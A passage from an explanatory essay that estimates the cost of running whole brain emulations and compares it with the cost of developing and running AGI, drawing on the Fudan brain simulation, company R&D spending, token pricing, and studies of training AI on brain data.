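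Ordinary server memory is much cheaper, at less than half a cent per gigabyte-hour from Nebius after its October price increase, but it is too slow. The memory traffic calculated above amounts to reading all the synapse data about three times a second, and a typical server processor with a terabyte of memory needs about two seconds to read its memory once. The emulation would run at a small fraction of normal speed, which would cancel most or all of the saving per hour of work.

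### The Fudan simulation

The human-scale model from Fudan University is the closest thing to a test of these estimates. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes running it with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, each with 16 gigabytes of memory. Schons says the run simulated about five minutes of brain activity.

The model used the simplest kind of neuron. To infer the wiring, the researchers took MRI scans of a member of their team, divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks, estimated how likely each block was to connect to each other block, and generated the individual connections from those probabilities. The scans could not show which way a fibre carries signals. The model also had too few synapses, with an average of about 550 per neuron, while Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real neurons can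 have as many as 10,000. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out signal delays, many types of receptor and ion channel, and learning.

Even so, the simulation was slow. When the model neurons fired about 7 times a second, one second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute. It took 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. The commonly quoted speed of 1/120 of real time therefore comes from the slowest run. Linear extrapolation suggests that even a nearly silent network would have taken about 50 seconds, so much of the time must have gone on work that doesn't depend on spikes.

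The simulation could also take steps of one millisecond, ten times longer than in the estimate above. When Lu and colleagues compared this with a much finer step, the neurons' voltages differed by around 5% over one simulated second, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. They judged this error acceptable for comparing the simulation with brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds. An emulation that has to work all day would presumably need shorter steps and more computing.

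The Fudan machine had 224 terabytes of GPU memory, or less than five bytes for each synapse. According to Lu and colleagues, a model with ten times as many synapses would need about nine times as much hardware. By that rule, a model with 170 trillion synapses would need about 47,000 of the same GPUs, which have as much memory as 9,400 H100s. This is close to the low estimate of 10,000 H100s, but the model can't learn and runs far below normal speed.

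One hour of brain time on the Fudan machine would take between 0.9 and 1.7 million chip-hours. At a guessed rental price of 50 cents an hour for such old chips, that would cost $460,000 to $830,000. An emulation at $40,000 an hour would have to run a much more detailed model for at most a tenth of that price.

### What limits the speed

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier paper on the same platform, identifies memory size, memory access and communication, rather than computation, as the bottlenecks. It argues that no existing technology could simulate a nearly complete and realistic human brain faster than real time.

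The underlying difficulty is that the steps have to run in order, because each depends on the one before. At normal speed, the computer has 100 microseconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step, and at five times normal speed it has 20. In that time, every chip has to update its neurons and synapses, exchange spikes with the others, and wait for the slowest to finish.

If 20,000 H100s share the brain, each holds about 4.3 million neurons. The neurons' equations take

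4.3 million neurons × 345 operations ≈ 1.5 billion operations per step

With 16-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 130 trillion general-purpose operations a second, so this takes 11 microseconds.

| Speed, relative to a living brain | Time for one step | Time left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | None |
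| 100× | 1 microsecond | None |

This hardware therefore seems limited to about five times normal speed, and memory bandwidth may keep an emulation well below that. With half the synapses removed, an emulation running at normal speed needs to move about 5 petabytes of data a second. When memory access is scattered, 20,000 H100s can move 6 to 18 petabytes a second, enough for 1.2 to 3.6 times normal speed. Software could increase this by storing synapses fed by the same neuron together.

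Adding chips would give each one fewer neurons to update, but it would raise the cost and would not shorten the time a message takes to cross the network. A round trip takes about a microsecond, so at 100 times normal speed messages would take up all the available time. With fewer, larger chips, each of the 5,600 B300s would hold 15 million neurons and need about 40 microseconds to update them, which limits the emulation to about 2.5 times normal speed at best. The very fast emulations that Hanson imagined would need a different kind of computer.

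Speed also affects R, the cost per hour of work. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour and runs five times faster than a person does five hours of work each hour, so R is $8,000. If memory traffic limits it to between 1.2 and 3.6 times a person's speed, R is between $33,000 and $11,000.

### The network between the chips

At the 2023 workshop, Michael Andregg of the company Fathom Radiant divided the computing needs of an emulation into memory, interconnects and processors. According to Foresight Institute, he thought people often overlook communication in their estimates, and he put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second.

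That price gives a rough upper limit on the cost of carrying spikes between chips. Suppose every synapse is on a different chip from the neuron that feeds it, and every spike sends a separate eight-byte message to each synapse it reaches. At one spike a second per neuron, that is 170 trillion messages, or about 11 million gigabits, a second. The equipment would cost $110 million, or $22 million a year over five years, a small addition to the $350 million a year for chips. Placing connected neurons on the same chip, or sending one message per chip instead of one per synapse, would reduce the cost considerably. Lu and colleagues used careful placement and two-stage routing to cut the heaviest traffic between their GPUs by up to about half.

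Enough network capacity to run an emulation at normal speed seems affordable. Delay is a more serious problem, because one late message holds up the entire brain, and buying more capacity does little to reduce delays.

Networks and memory also improve slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, the peak arithmetic speed of computing hardware has grown by a factor of 3 every two years, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth by 1.4. Over ten years, those rates produce increases of about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. An emulation depends mainly on memory and networks, so forecasts based on the falling price of arithmetic will underestimate its cost.

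### Carlsmith's lower estimate

People discussing the brain's computing power often cite a much lower figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that this is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. The figure is 14,000 times lower than the step-by-step estimate above and over 300 times lower than the event-driven one. It is also about the advertised speed of a single H100, which rents for $2 or $3 an hour.

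But Carlsmith was estimating how much computing would match the brain's performance if someone had the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. The software wouldn't have to copy any brain or work the way brains do. His figure is therefore better evidence about the cost of running AGI than about the cost of running an emulation. It also suggests that a faithful copy does far more arithmetic than its thinking requires, and that a simplified emulation might manage with much less.

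Less arithmetic would not reduce the memory, though. If an emulation keeps just one byte for each synapse, it needs

170 trillion bytes ÷ 80 billion bytes per H100 ≈ 2,100 H100s

At $2 an hour each, 2,100 H100s cost about $4,200 an hour, even if the arithmetic needs no additional chips. One byte per synapse is also very little. If each chip holds 4.3 million neurons, recording which neuron a synapse belongs to takes 23 bits, or nearly three bytes, before storing anything about the synapse's strength. An emulation can use fewer than 2,100 H100s only if it leaves out synapses or represents what they do more compactly.

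### Why copies can't share their memory

AI models need a lot of memory too, but many users can share it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of about 13 H100s. The parameters stay fixed while the model runs, so the chips can read each one from memory once and apply it to many users' requests at the same time (batching). Each user adds only a temporary record of their conversation. If 100 people use the model at once, each user's share of the parameters takes up about an eighth of a chip's memory, plus room for that record.

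Frozen emulations of one person could share some of their memory in a similar way. They would all have the same wiring and long-term synapse strengths, so every copy could use one stored set. Each copy would still need its own voltages and short-term synapse variables. Sharing would save less memory traffic than it does for an AI model, because the copies would use different synapses at any given moment.

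Even this limited sharing fails if the emulations learn. Once two copies have different experiences, their synapses begin to change in different ways, and each copy needs its own record of them. Storing only the differences from the original might be possible, but it would help less as a copy gained experience. A million learning copies of one engineer would need 20 billion H100s at the central estimate.

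An AI system that learned by changing its parameters separately for each user would lose the same advantage. Current AI products mostly avoid this by keeping the parameters fixed and giving the model notes and documents to read. They stay cheap to run partly because they don't learn the way an emulated worker would.

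## What AGI costs: training, research and use

AGI doesn't exist yet, so the best guide to its cost is what companies spend on AI now. Published figures range from a few hundred million dollars to more than $700 billion a year, mostly because they measure different things. The smallest cover a single training run, while larger ones cover all the research behind a model or the whole industry's investment.

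### One training run

The final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with the formula

cost = operations ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

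Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main stage of training. At 30% and $2 per chip-hour, on chips as fast as an H100, Grok 4 would have cost

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $940 million

The rent could have been higher, because chips run less efficiently in the later stage of training, when the model practises tasks and learns from the results.

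Companies that own their chips pay less. Epoch AI says the largest known data center cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 for each H100-equivalent. Spread over five years, that is $1.14 an hour, which would reduce the cost of Grok 4 to about $530 million before electricity. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which counts hardware wear and energy, agrees with this estimate. It puts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

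In Epoch AI's summary of *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, and energy for only 2–6%. Adding staff to an estimate that covers only hardware and energy would therefore raise it by 40–95%. The paper estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

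There seems to be no public estimate of the training cost of the closed models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Extrapolating from older models is risky, because a newer model doesn't always take more computing to train. OpenAI historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

### The research behind it

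Before a final training run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese AI developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
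|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are uncertain. For example, one video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training total, and it could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. But for all three companies, the final runs cost much less than the work that led up to them.

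Spending has grown enormously since then. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this, and serving free users took at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

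Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. If two thirds still went to research and internal use, that part would now cost about $26 billion a year. (The amended filing also shows a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, a substantial portion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities. It says little about the cost of research.)

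Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but this includes the computing used to serve customers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked OpenAI accounts that show total costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025.

It is unclear how much of the research cost belongs to any one model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 didn't earn back its research costs in its four months as OpenAI's leading model, but adds that the same research probably informs its successors. AGI would build on all its developer's earlier research, so the relevant cost is the total spent on research up to that point.

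### The industry's investment

The largest figures are for capital spending, which covers data centers, chips and other long-lived equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the accounts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Together the companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and they expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The full-year figure is slightly lower than their July forecast because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion after delays in getting capacity from other companies. The *Financial Times*, as relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (roughly, "Tech giants lost $900 billion of market value because of AI"), puts the quarterly total at $207 billion.

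Only part of this money goes towards AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Google and Meta also use their chips for cloud customers and recommendation systems. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that some of the spending goes on leases and power contracts for future data centers, and on maintaining existing systems.

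Company plans for the coming years are about as large. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for computing, then raised it in a July presentation to $856 billion through the end of 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's amended filing lists about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Some of those contracts last until 2036, and Anthropic can leave a few of them early.

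### Which figure belongs in the formula

R&D spending is the best measure of T, the cost of developing AGI in the break-even formula. The cost of the final training run alone is too low because it leaves out the earlier experiments the run depends on. Capital spending is too high because data centers also do other work, and because their owners recover the cost through the price of chip-hours. That price is already part of r, the cost of running AGI for an hour of work, so adding capital spending to T would count the same chips twice.

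Suppose OpenAI reaches AGI at the end of 2030 and spends two thirds of its projected $856 billion on R&D, the same share as Anthropic in early 2026. T would then be roughly $570 billion, plus staff and whatever OpenAI spent before 2026. Reaching AGI earlier would cost much less, since most of the projected spending comes late. If several companies race to build AGI, the world will pay several times for similar research.

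AI developers can also sell their unfinished work, so investors don't have to fund all of T. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* says OpenAI expects $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030 and a shortfall of $278 billion. Anthropic has needed even less outside money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

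### The price of a task

Companies usually charge for AI by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. The price of a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the price per token.

Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Each level is a test score, so developers can reach it with newer, smaller models that cost less to run. The price of using the best available model has therefore fallen much more slowly, if at all.

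Token use has gone up, however. Agents use more tokens than chatbots because they plan, use tools, look at the results and try again. Quartz (2026) describes a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab which found that agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and code reasoning. A thousandfold increase in tokens would be offset in just over three years if prices fell 9-fold a year, or in about one year if they fell 900-fold.

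Much of the increase comes from rereading. At each step, the model has to take account of everything that has happened so far. If every step adds k tokens to the history, then over n steps the model processes

k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1)/2 tokens

After 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 20 million tokens because it rereads the history at each step. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens processed. Developers can save the results of earlier reading, which makes rereading much cheaper but not free.

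The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of running models will remain a burden. He thinks that expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, mainly makes models use more computing each time they work. Jean-Stanislas Denain replied, in a newsletter summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that the cost of a given capability is still falling fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited.

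Ord and Denain could both be right, because they are describing different costs. A customer who always uses the newest model on the hardest task it can manage may see bills rise every year, even as last year's task gets cheaper. Anthropic also reports lower costs for a given task. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. Anthropic has an interest in making its own products look cheap. Chip rents rose over the same year, so any savings probably came from better software and models.

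A fixed task is the more relevant case for labour, because an employer who wants a contract reviewed needs a model that can review contracts reliably, and has no reason to pay for a better one.

### A day's work by an agent

The computing for an AI agent doing professional work might cost only 52 cents an hour, by a rough calculation. This assumes that 100 agents share the trillion-parameter model described earlier, which fills the memory of about 13 H100s, and that each agent needs 10 gigabytes for the record of its own work. These records fill another 13 chips. At $2 an hour each, the 26 chips cost $52 an hour, split among the 100 agents.

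Suppose the task would take a person eight hours and an agent three, and that the agent succeeds half the time, so it needs two attempts on average. The example assumes that customers pay 6.8 times the cost of the computing, which was the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its spending on serving customers in the first half of 2026. It also assumes that someone paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking the result.

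| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing for one attempt | $1.56 |
| Computing for two attempts | $3.12 |
| What the customer pays for two attempts | About $21 |
| Half an hour of checking | $50 |
| Total for the customer | About $71 |
| The same day's work by a person at $100 an hour | $800 |

Computing costs 39 cents per hour of professional work, which is the value of r in this example. All the inputs except the serving ratio are assumptions. A larger model, a longer task or a lower success rate could easily raise the cost tenfold, but that would still be only about $4 per hour. When computing costs 39 cents, checking costs the customer more than twice as much as the AI does, so a more reliable agent would save more money than a cheaper one.

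Prices may stay well above r for some time because chips are scarce. Anthropic says demand for its models consistently exceeds the computing it has. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33–171 million agents at once if all of them used frontier models, the most capable ones available. Under the example's assumptions, that many agents working around the clock could do about 0.4–2 trillion hours of professional work a year, compared with the several trillion hours that people work. The same memory could support billions of agents if they used efficient open models, which anyone can download and run.

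### Why the yardstick moves

The cost of AGI will depend on the year in which it is measured, because a given capability gets cheaper while companies spend more to reach the next one. Capabilities get cheaper partly through algorithmic efficiency, as researchers find methods that need less computing for the same result. Distillation also lowers the cost by training a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a large one.

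Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. By May 2026, the best open models of any size were about four months behind the best closed ones.

Imitators can save on research as well. If most R&D money goes on finding out what works, a company that learns this from its rivals can skip much of the expense. Consistent with this, MiniMax spent a far larger share of its budget on final runs than OpenAI did. Denain and Wu also cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to copy its abilities. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu say three companies are too few to settle the matter. If the pattern holds for AGI, the second company to build it will have a much smaller T than the first.

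Meanwhile, total spending keeps rising. Epoch AI reports that spending on computing grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Axios calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which something becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that their total spending rises.

The first AGI might therefore be expensive to run, but probably not for long. Suppose it needs 100 times as much computing per hour of work as the agent in the example, so that r starts at $39. If the cost then falls 9-fold a year, the slowest rate Epoch AI has found, r will be $4.33 after one year and 48 cents after two. The fall could well be slower, because it is easier to match a test score cheaply than to match everything a capable worker does. At 3-fold a year, r would take four years to reach 48 cents. Because r could change this quickly, anyone claiming parity with AGI has to specify the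 year of the AGI they mean.

### How close current AI is to AGI

AI systems can already finish some projects that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten a 16,000-line bioinformatics program on its own. But most jobs are harder than a programming task with exact specifications and a way to test the result, because employees have to work out what their colleagues want and learn from experience over months. Epoch AI also reviewed benchmarks of paid digital work and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can fully automate a job.

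Forecasters disagree about how long the remaining steps will take. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic has built its core business plan around AI that improves AI, and claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI. This suggests that it expects AI to take over much of a research job fairly soon. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts AGI five to ten years away but allows for twenty. In a September 2025 podcast about forecasts up to 2040, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI were extremely uncertain about anything after 2035. Five more years of research spending at the rate OpenAI projects for 2030 could add well over a trillion dollars to T, although by then AI short of AGI might be doing much of the work that employers would otherwise have wanted emulations to do.

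## How much cheaper emulations could become

At present prices, emulations would be cheaper than AGI only for a tiny amount of work. To put numbers into Cannell's condition, suppose that all the fixed costs of emulation come to $5 billion and that AGI costs $10 billion to develop. An hour of emulated work costs $40,000, and an hour of AGI's work costs so little that it can be ignored. The break-even point is then

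H* = ($10 billion − $5 billion) ÷ $40,000 per hour = 125,000 hours

At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 62 working years. An employer who needed 62 people for one year would break even, and one who needed more would do better to pay for AGI.

### Parity with the researched figures

AGI will probably cost much more than $10 billion to develop. The estimate of T based on OpenAI's spending plans was about $570 billion. Emulation's fixed costs could also be far higher, since a scan might cost $100 billion and proofreading with today's software another $100 billion to $1 trillion.

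| AGI development | Emulation's fixed costs | Break-even point | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 125,000 hours | 62 |
| $570 billion | $5 billion | 14 million hours | 7,100 |
| $570 billion | $200 billion | 9 million hours | 4,600 |
| $570 billion | $1.1 trillion | None, AGI is always cheaper | None |

Even in the best case for emulation, the break-even point is 14 million hours of work, only about as much as the world's labour force does in one minute, averaged over the whole year. If emulations ran five times faster than people, an hour of their work would cost $8,000 and the break-even point would rise to about 70 million hours, or roughly five minutes of the world's work.

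The best case is also hard to achieve. A fixed cost of $5 billion leaves almost no money for proofreading, so software would have to do nearly all of it. If that software is AGI, someone has already paid the $570 billion, and emulation can't save that money. The low figure therefore makes emulation more competitive only if narrower software can do the proofreading before AGI exists.

Charging the whole $570 billion to one project also biases the comparison against AGI, because no single employer has to decide whether to fund all of it. The break-even point is more useful for comparing the two options for society as a whole than for guiding any particular buyer.

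### Compared with a professional

A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour, so an emulation at $40,000 an hour costs 200 times as much. If the emulation ran at five times normal speed for the same hourly cost, it would still cost 40 times as much for the same work.

This comparison leaves out sleep. Employers don't pay for the hours human employees sleep, but a faithful emulation presumably needs sleep too, and would use as many chips asleep as working. An emulation that slept eight hours for every eight it worked would cost $80,000 per working hour. Restarting a rested copy every day, as Hanson suggests, avoids most of this expense, but the copy doesn't remember what was learned the day before.

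On the other hand, $200 an hour is the price of an ordinary expert, and nobody would choose to copy one. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would have to earn $80 million a year to cost $40,000 an hour. A few people earn that much, but largely because nobody else can do quite what they do, and copies of them would lower the price of their work.

### Compared with AI on the same chips

The 20,000 H100s that run one emulation could run about 77,000 AI agents if 26 chips serve 100 agents, as in the earlier example. On the same assumptions, the agents would do about 100,000 hours of professional work in the time the emulation did one to five hours.

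Those agents may not be able to do the job, however. Many agents that can't manage a project for six months can't replace one worker who can. The figures also come from current AI, not AGI. If AGI needs 100 times as much computing for the same work, the advantage falls to about 1,000 hours for each hour at normal speed.

The agents also share one set of fixed parameters, whereas a useful emulation has to learn. The comparison is fairer if each AI worker learns on the job by changing its own copy of a trillion parameters. Each worker then needs at least 13 chips of its own, which cost $26 an hour, and the emulation's hardware could hold about 1,500 such workers. AI would lose most of its advantage from sharing memory, but it would still be far cheaper than emulation.

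Comparing costs by the price of text gives a larger ratio but is less informative. At $30 per million tokens, a 2,000-word memo of about 3,000 tokens costs nine cents to generate. An emulation that took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. But a memo usually also requires research and revision, and an AI agent that had to read a hundred documents and redraft the memo several times could cost many times more than nine cents.

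### What parity with a human wage would take

To cost no more than the professional, an emulation would have to run on 100 H100s, which rent for $200 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. That is a 200-fold reduction from the central estimate. Matching the AI agent in the earlier example, which costs 39 cents an hour, would take a reduction of about 100,000-fold.

The 100 chips have 8 terabytes of memory in total, which is less than half a bit for each of the 170 trillion synapses. Even recording whether a synapse is strong or weak takes one bit, so compressing synapses individually cannot be enough. Builders would have to remove most of the synapses or represent them collectively.

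Cheaper hardware would eventually bring the cost of emulations closer to human wages. If the amount of memory a dollar buys grew 1.6-fold every two years, the rate at which memory bandwidth has grown, a 200-fold improvement would take about 23 years. AI would benefit from the same improvement, so waiting would do little to close the cost gap between emulations and AGI.

### Pruning synapses

Removing weak synapses is the most direct way to save memory. The table starts from an emulation that keeps all its synapses and can learn.

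| Synapses removed | Synapses left per neuron | H100s for memory | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 2,000 | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| 55% | 900 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| 90% | 200 | 4,400 | $8,800 |
| 99% | 20 | 440 | $880 |
| 99.8% | 4 or 5 | 100 | $200 |

The central estimate already assumes that builders can remove 55% of synapses. Removing 90% would cut the cost by a further factor of about 4.5, if the model still worked. Pruning alone can't bring the cost down to a human wage, because it would have to leave only four or five synapses per neuron, and a brain with so few could hardly work like the original.

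Engineers prune artificial neural networks and usually retrain what is left to recover the lost performance. Builders of an emulation could do the same by adjusting the remaining synapses until the activity matches that of the full model. But they would have to run the full model first. They would also need to check that the pruned version still learned in the same way, because a weak synapse that may contribute little now might have grown stronger later.

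### Simpler neurons and specialised chips

Simpler neuron models save little on their own, because memory for synapses is the main expense, but they become necessary once pruning has reduced that memory. The five-compartment neurons in the central estimate need about 2,300 H100s for their arithmetic even at full efficiency, so the last two rows of the table are possible only with simpler neurons. Neurons that took 10 operations per step instead of 345 would need only about 66 H100s.

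No one yet knows whether such simple neurons would be enough. The fruit fly model described earlier reproduced parts of feeding and grooming with very simple neurons, but it didn't learn. If the branches of a human neuron do important computing, a simpler model would have to do that computing elsewhere.

According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* (2025), the field has moved from specialised supercomputers to GPUs. A chip designed for brain emulation could instead place processing next to large amounts of cheap memory. Ordinary server memory rents for just under half a cent per gigabyte-hour. If such a chip made that memory fast enough, the 1.6 petabytes in the central estimate would cost nearly $8,000 an hour, a fivefold saving before the cost of designing the chip.

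Existing event-driven chips are much further from running an emulation for $200 an hour. Matching the brain's synapses would take more than 1,300 of Intel's Hala Point systems. To stay within that budget, each system could cost at most 15 cents an hour, or about $6,600 over five years.

Analog chips might save more by storing each synapse in the physical state of a device, much as a brain does, which would avoid moving data between memory and processor. But reading out an exact copy of those states could be slow and expensive, which would make emulated workers less valuable, since cheap copying is their main economic attraction. Chips for emulations would also have no customers until emulations exist, whereas AI companies already buy enough chips to pay for new designs every year.

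### Distilling an emulation

Distillation could in principle save more than any of these. Builders would run the full emulation, record what it does, and train a smaller network to do the same. The smaller network could use the dense matrix arithmetic that AI chips do best, and it would not have to represent every synapse.

The training data could be what the emulation sees and hears, and what it says and does in response. This data is expensive. If the emulation speaks 150 words a minute and costs $40,000 an hour to run, each word costs about $4.40. The builders could instead record the spikes that enter and leave each brain region, and train a separate small network to replace that region. At one spike per neuron per second, the emulation produces 86 billion spikes every second, so internal recordings would provide far more training data.

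Copying a few seconds of behaviour is much easier than copying several months of it. The synapses barely change in a few seconds, so the network only has to learn how a nearly fixed brain responds. Over months, experience alters later responses, so the network also has to reproduce how the person learns, and small errors have time to build up.

Examples of long-term change are also scarce. Running an emulation for six months at normal speed costs about $175 million. Builders could cut the recording into more than three million five-second examples of short-term behaviour, but the whole recording would be only one example of how six months can change a person. A thousand such recordings would cost $175 billion, or $35 billion at five times normal speed. The copies would also live through a combined 500 years, which is a serious moral objection if they are conscious.

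Nobody knows how small the final network could be. If matching the brain's performance takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, roughly one H100 could do the arithmetic, at a cost well below a human wage. But according to the summary published by Open Philanthropy, such a computer would also need enough memory and memory bandwidth, and training a machine-learning system takes much more computing than using it.

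At some point, a distilled emulation also stops being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues define a biologically faithful emulation as one with a wiring diagram of all the neurons, detailed models of their electrical activity, various neural and non-neural cell types, and chemical signalling. A distilled network would fail to meet that definition almost immediately. The roadmap's definition is more flexible because it allows different levels of description. If each region's replacement receives the same signals, sends the same signals and changes in the same way as the original, the result could still count as an emulation at the level of regions. A network that learned only from the person's outward behaviour would be a simulation, however accurate. That difference would probably matter to someone who hoped to survive as an upload, though an employer might not care about it.

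### Scanning less of each brain

In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* (an AUNN is a type of neural network), Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, proposes using neural networks to reduce the cost of scanning too. Each brain region would be modelled by its own module. The modules would learn from whatever data exist for their regions, and would also have to reproduce measurements of the whole brain, such as electrical activity at the scalp or even personality and IQ scores. After training on many people, the model would supply what human brains have in common, so technicians would scan only the regions that make a particular person different.

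If scanning 1% of the brain were enough, the scan might cost $40 million to $1 billion instead of $4 billion to $100 billion. Branwen is optimistic because people's brains grow from nearly identical genomes and learn about the same world. He also argues that personal identity survives large changes to most of the brain, though damage to certain regions can alter it severely.

He admits to "furiously handwaving" about how the whole-brain measurements would train the modules. The Fudan simulation is a reason for caution, because it closely matched a real person's brain scan even though its synapses were largely invented. A module could likewise replace a person's real memory with a plausible false one. That might be acceptable in a worker whose skills could be tested, but it would be much worse for someone who wanted to keep their own memories.

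### Branwen's middle way

In *WBE and DRL*, Branwen describes a cheaper way to use brain data without copying anyone's brain. Developers would train an ordinary AI system on a task and also reward it for matching recordings of people's brains as they do the same task. A system learning to recognise images, for example, might learn to treat two pictures as similar if they produce similar brain activity. Branwen credits the idea to the online commentator starspawn0, and calls whole brain emulation "in some ways, the worst and least efficient way of approaching AGI".

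He thinks such imitation could plausibly produce AGI long before anyone emulates a brain. But he doesn't claim that the method beats others on any task yet, and he suspects that a simpler approach using a lot more ordinary data usually works.

Recent tests mostly support both his interest and his caution. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained small speech models to predict brain scans of three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The models got better at two speech tasks, but only as much as models trained without brain scans to match the internal activity of Llama 2, an existing language model.

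In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models of up to about a billion parameters to predict brain scans less well while predicting text equally well. On a collection of more than 200 language datasets, these models did worse overall than models trained the same way with the scans in shuffled order. Training models to predict the scans better improved performance. The results were weaker and less consistent for GPT-2, one of the three model families. The experiment suggests that good language models need some of the information that also predicts brain activity, but they can evidently get most of it from text.

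*Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (Kapitonova and Ball, 2026) is the most direct test of whether brain recordings add anything to recordings of behaviour. They trained networks to move a simulated arm to a target, and rewarded some of them for internal activity that correlated with recordings from a macaque's motor cortex. These networks had a median error 11–73% lower than networks trained on the task alone. But networks that learned from macaque hand movements also improved, and had the lowest error in 8 of 18 comparisons. The networks that learned from brain recordings had the lowest error in the other 10. Pooled results favoured the brain recordings on two of the three sets of targets, with no significant difference on the third. Brain recordings therefore seem to have added something, though much of the benefit was available from recordings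 of movement.

Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, worked out mathematically when brain data is worth buying. They measured its value as v, the number of extra ordinary training examples that would improve the model equally. If a developer already has n ordinary examples, the brain data saves a share of

v ÷ (n + v)

In their model, v approaches a fixed limit as data accumulates, so the share of training data saved shrinks towards zero. For example, brain data worth a million examples saves half the training data for a developer who has a million examples, but only 0.1% for one who has a billion. Lewis and colleagues conclude that brain data is worth collecting only under narrow cost conditions, and then only in small amounts. Their model is linear, unlike brains or modern AI, so the exact limits may not apply to either.

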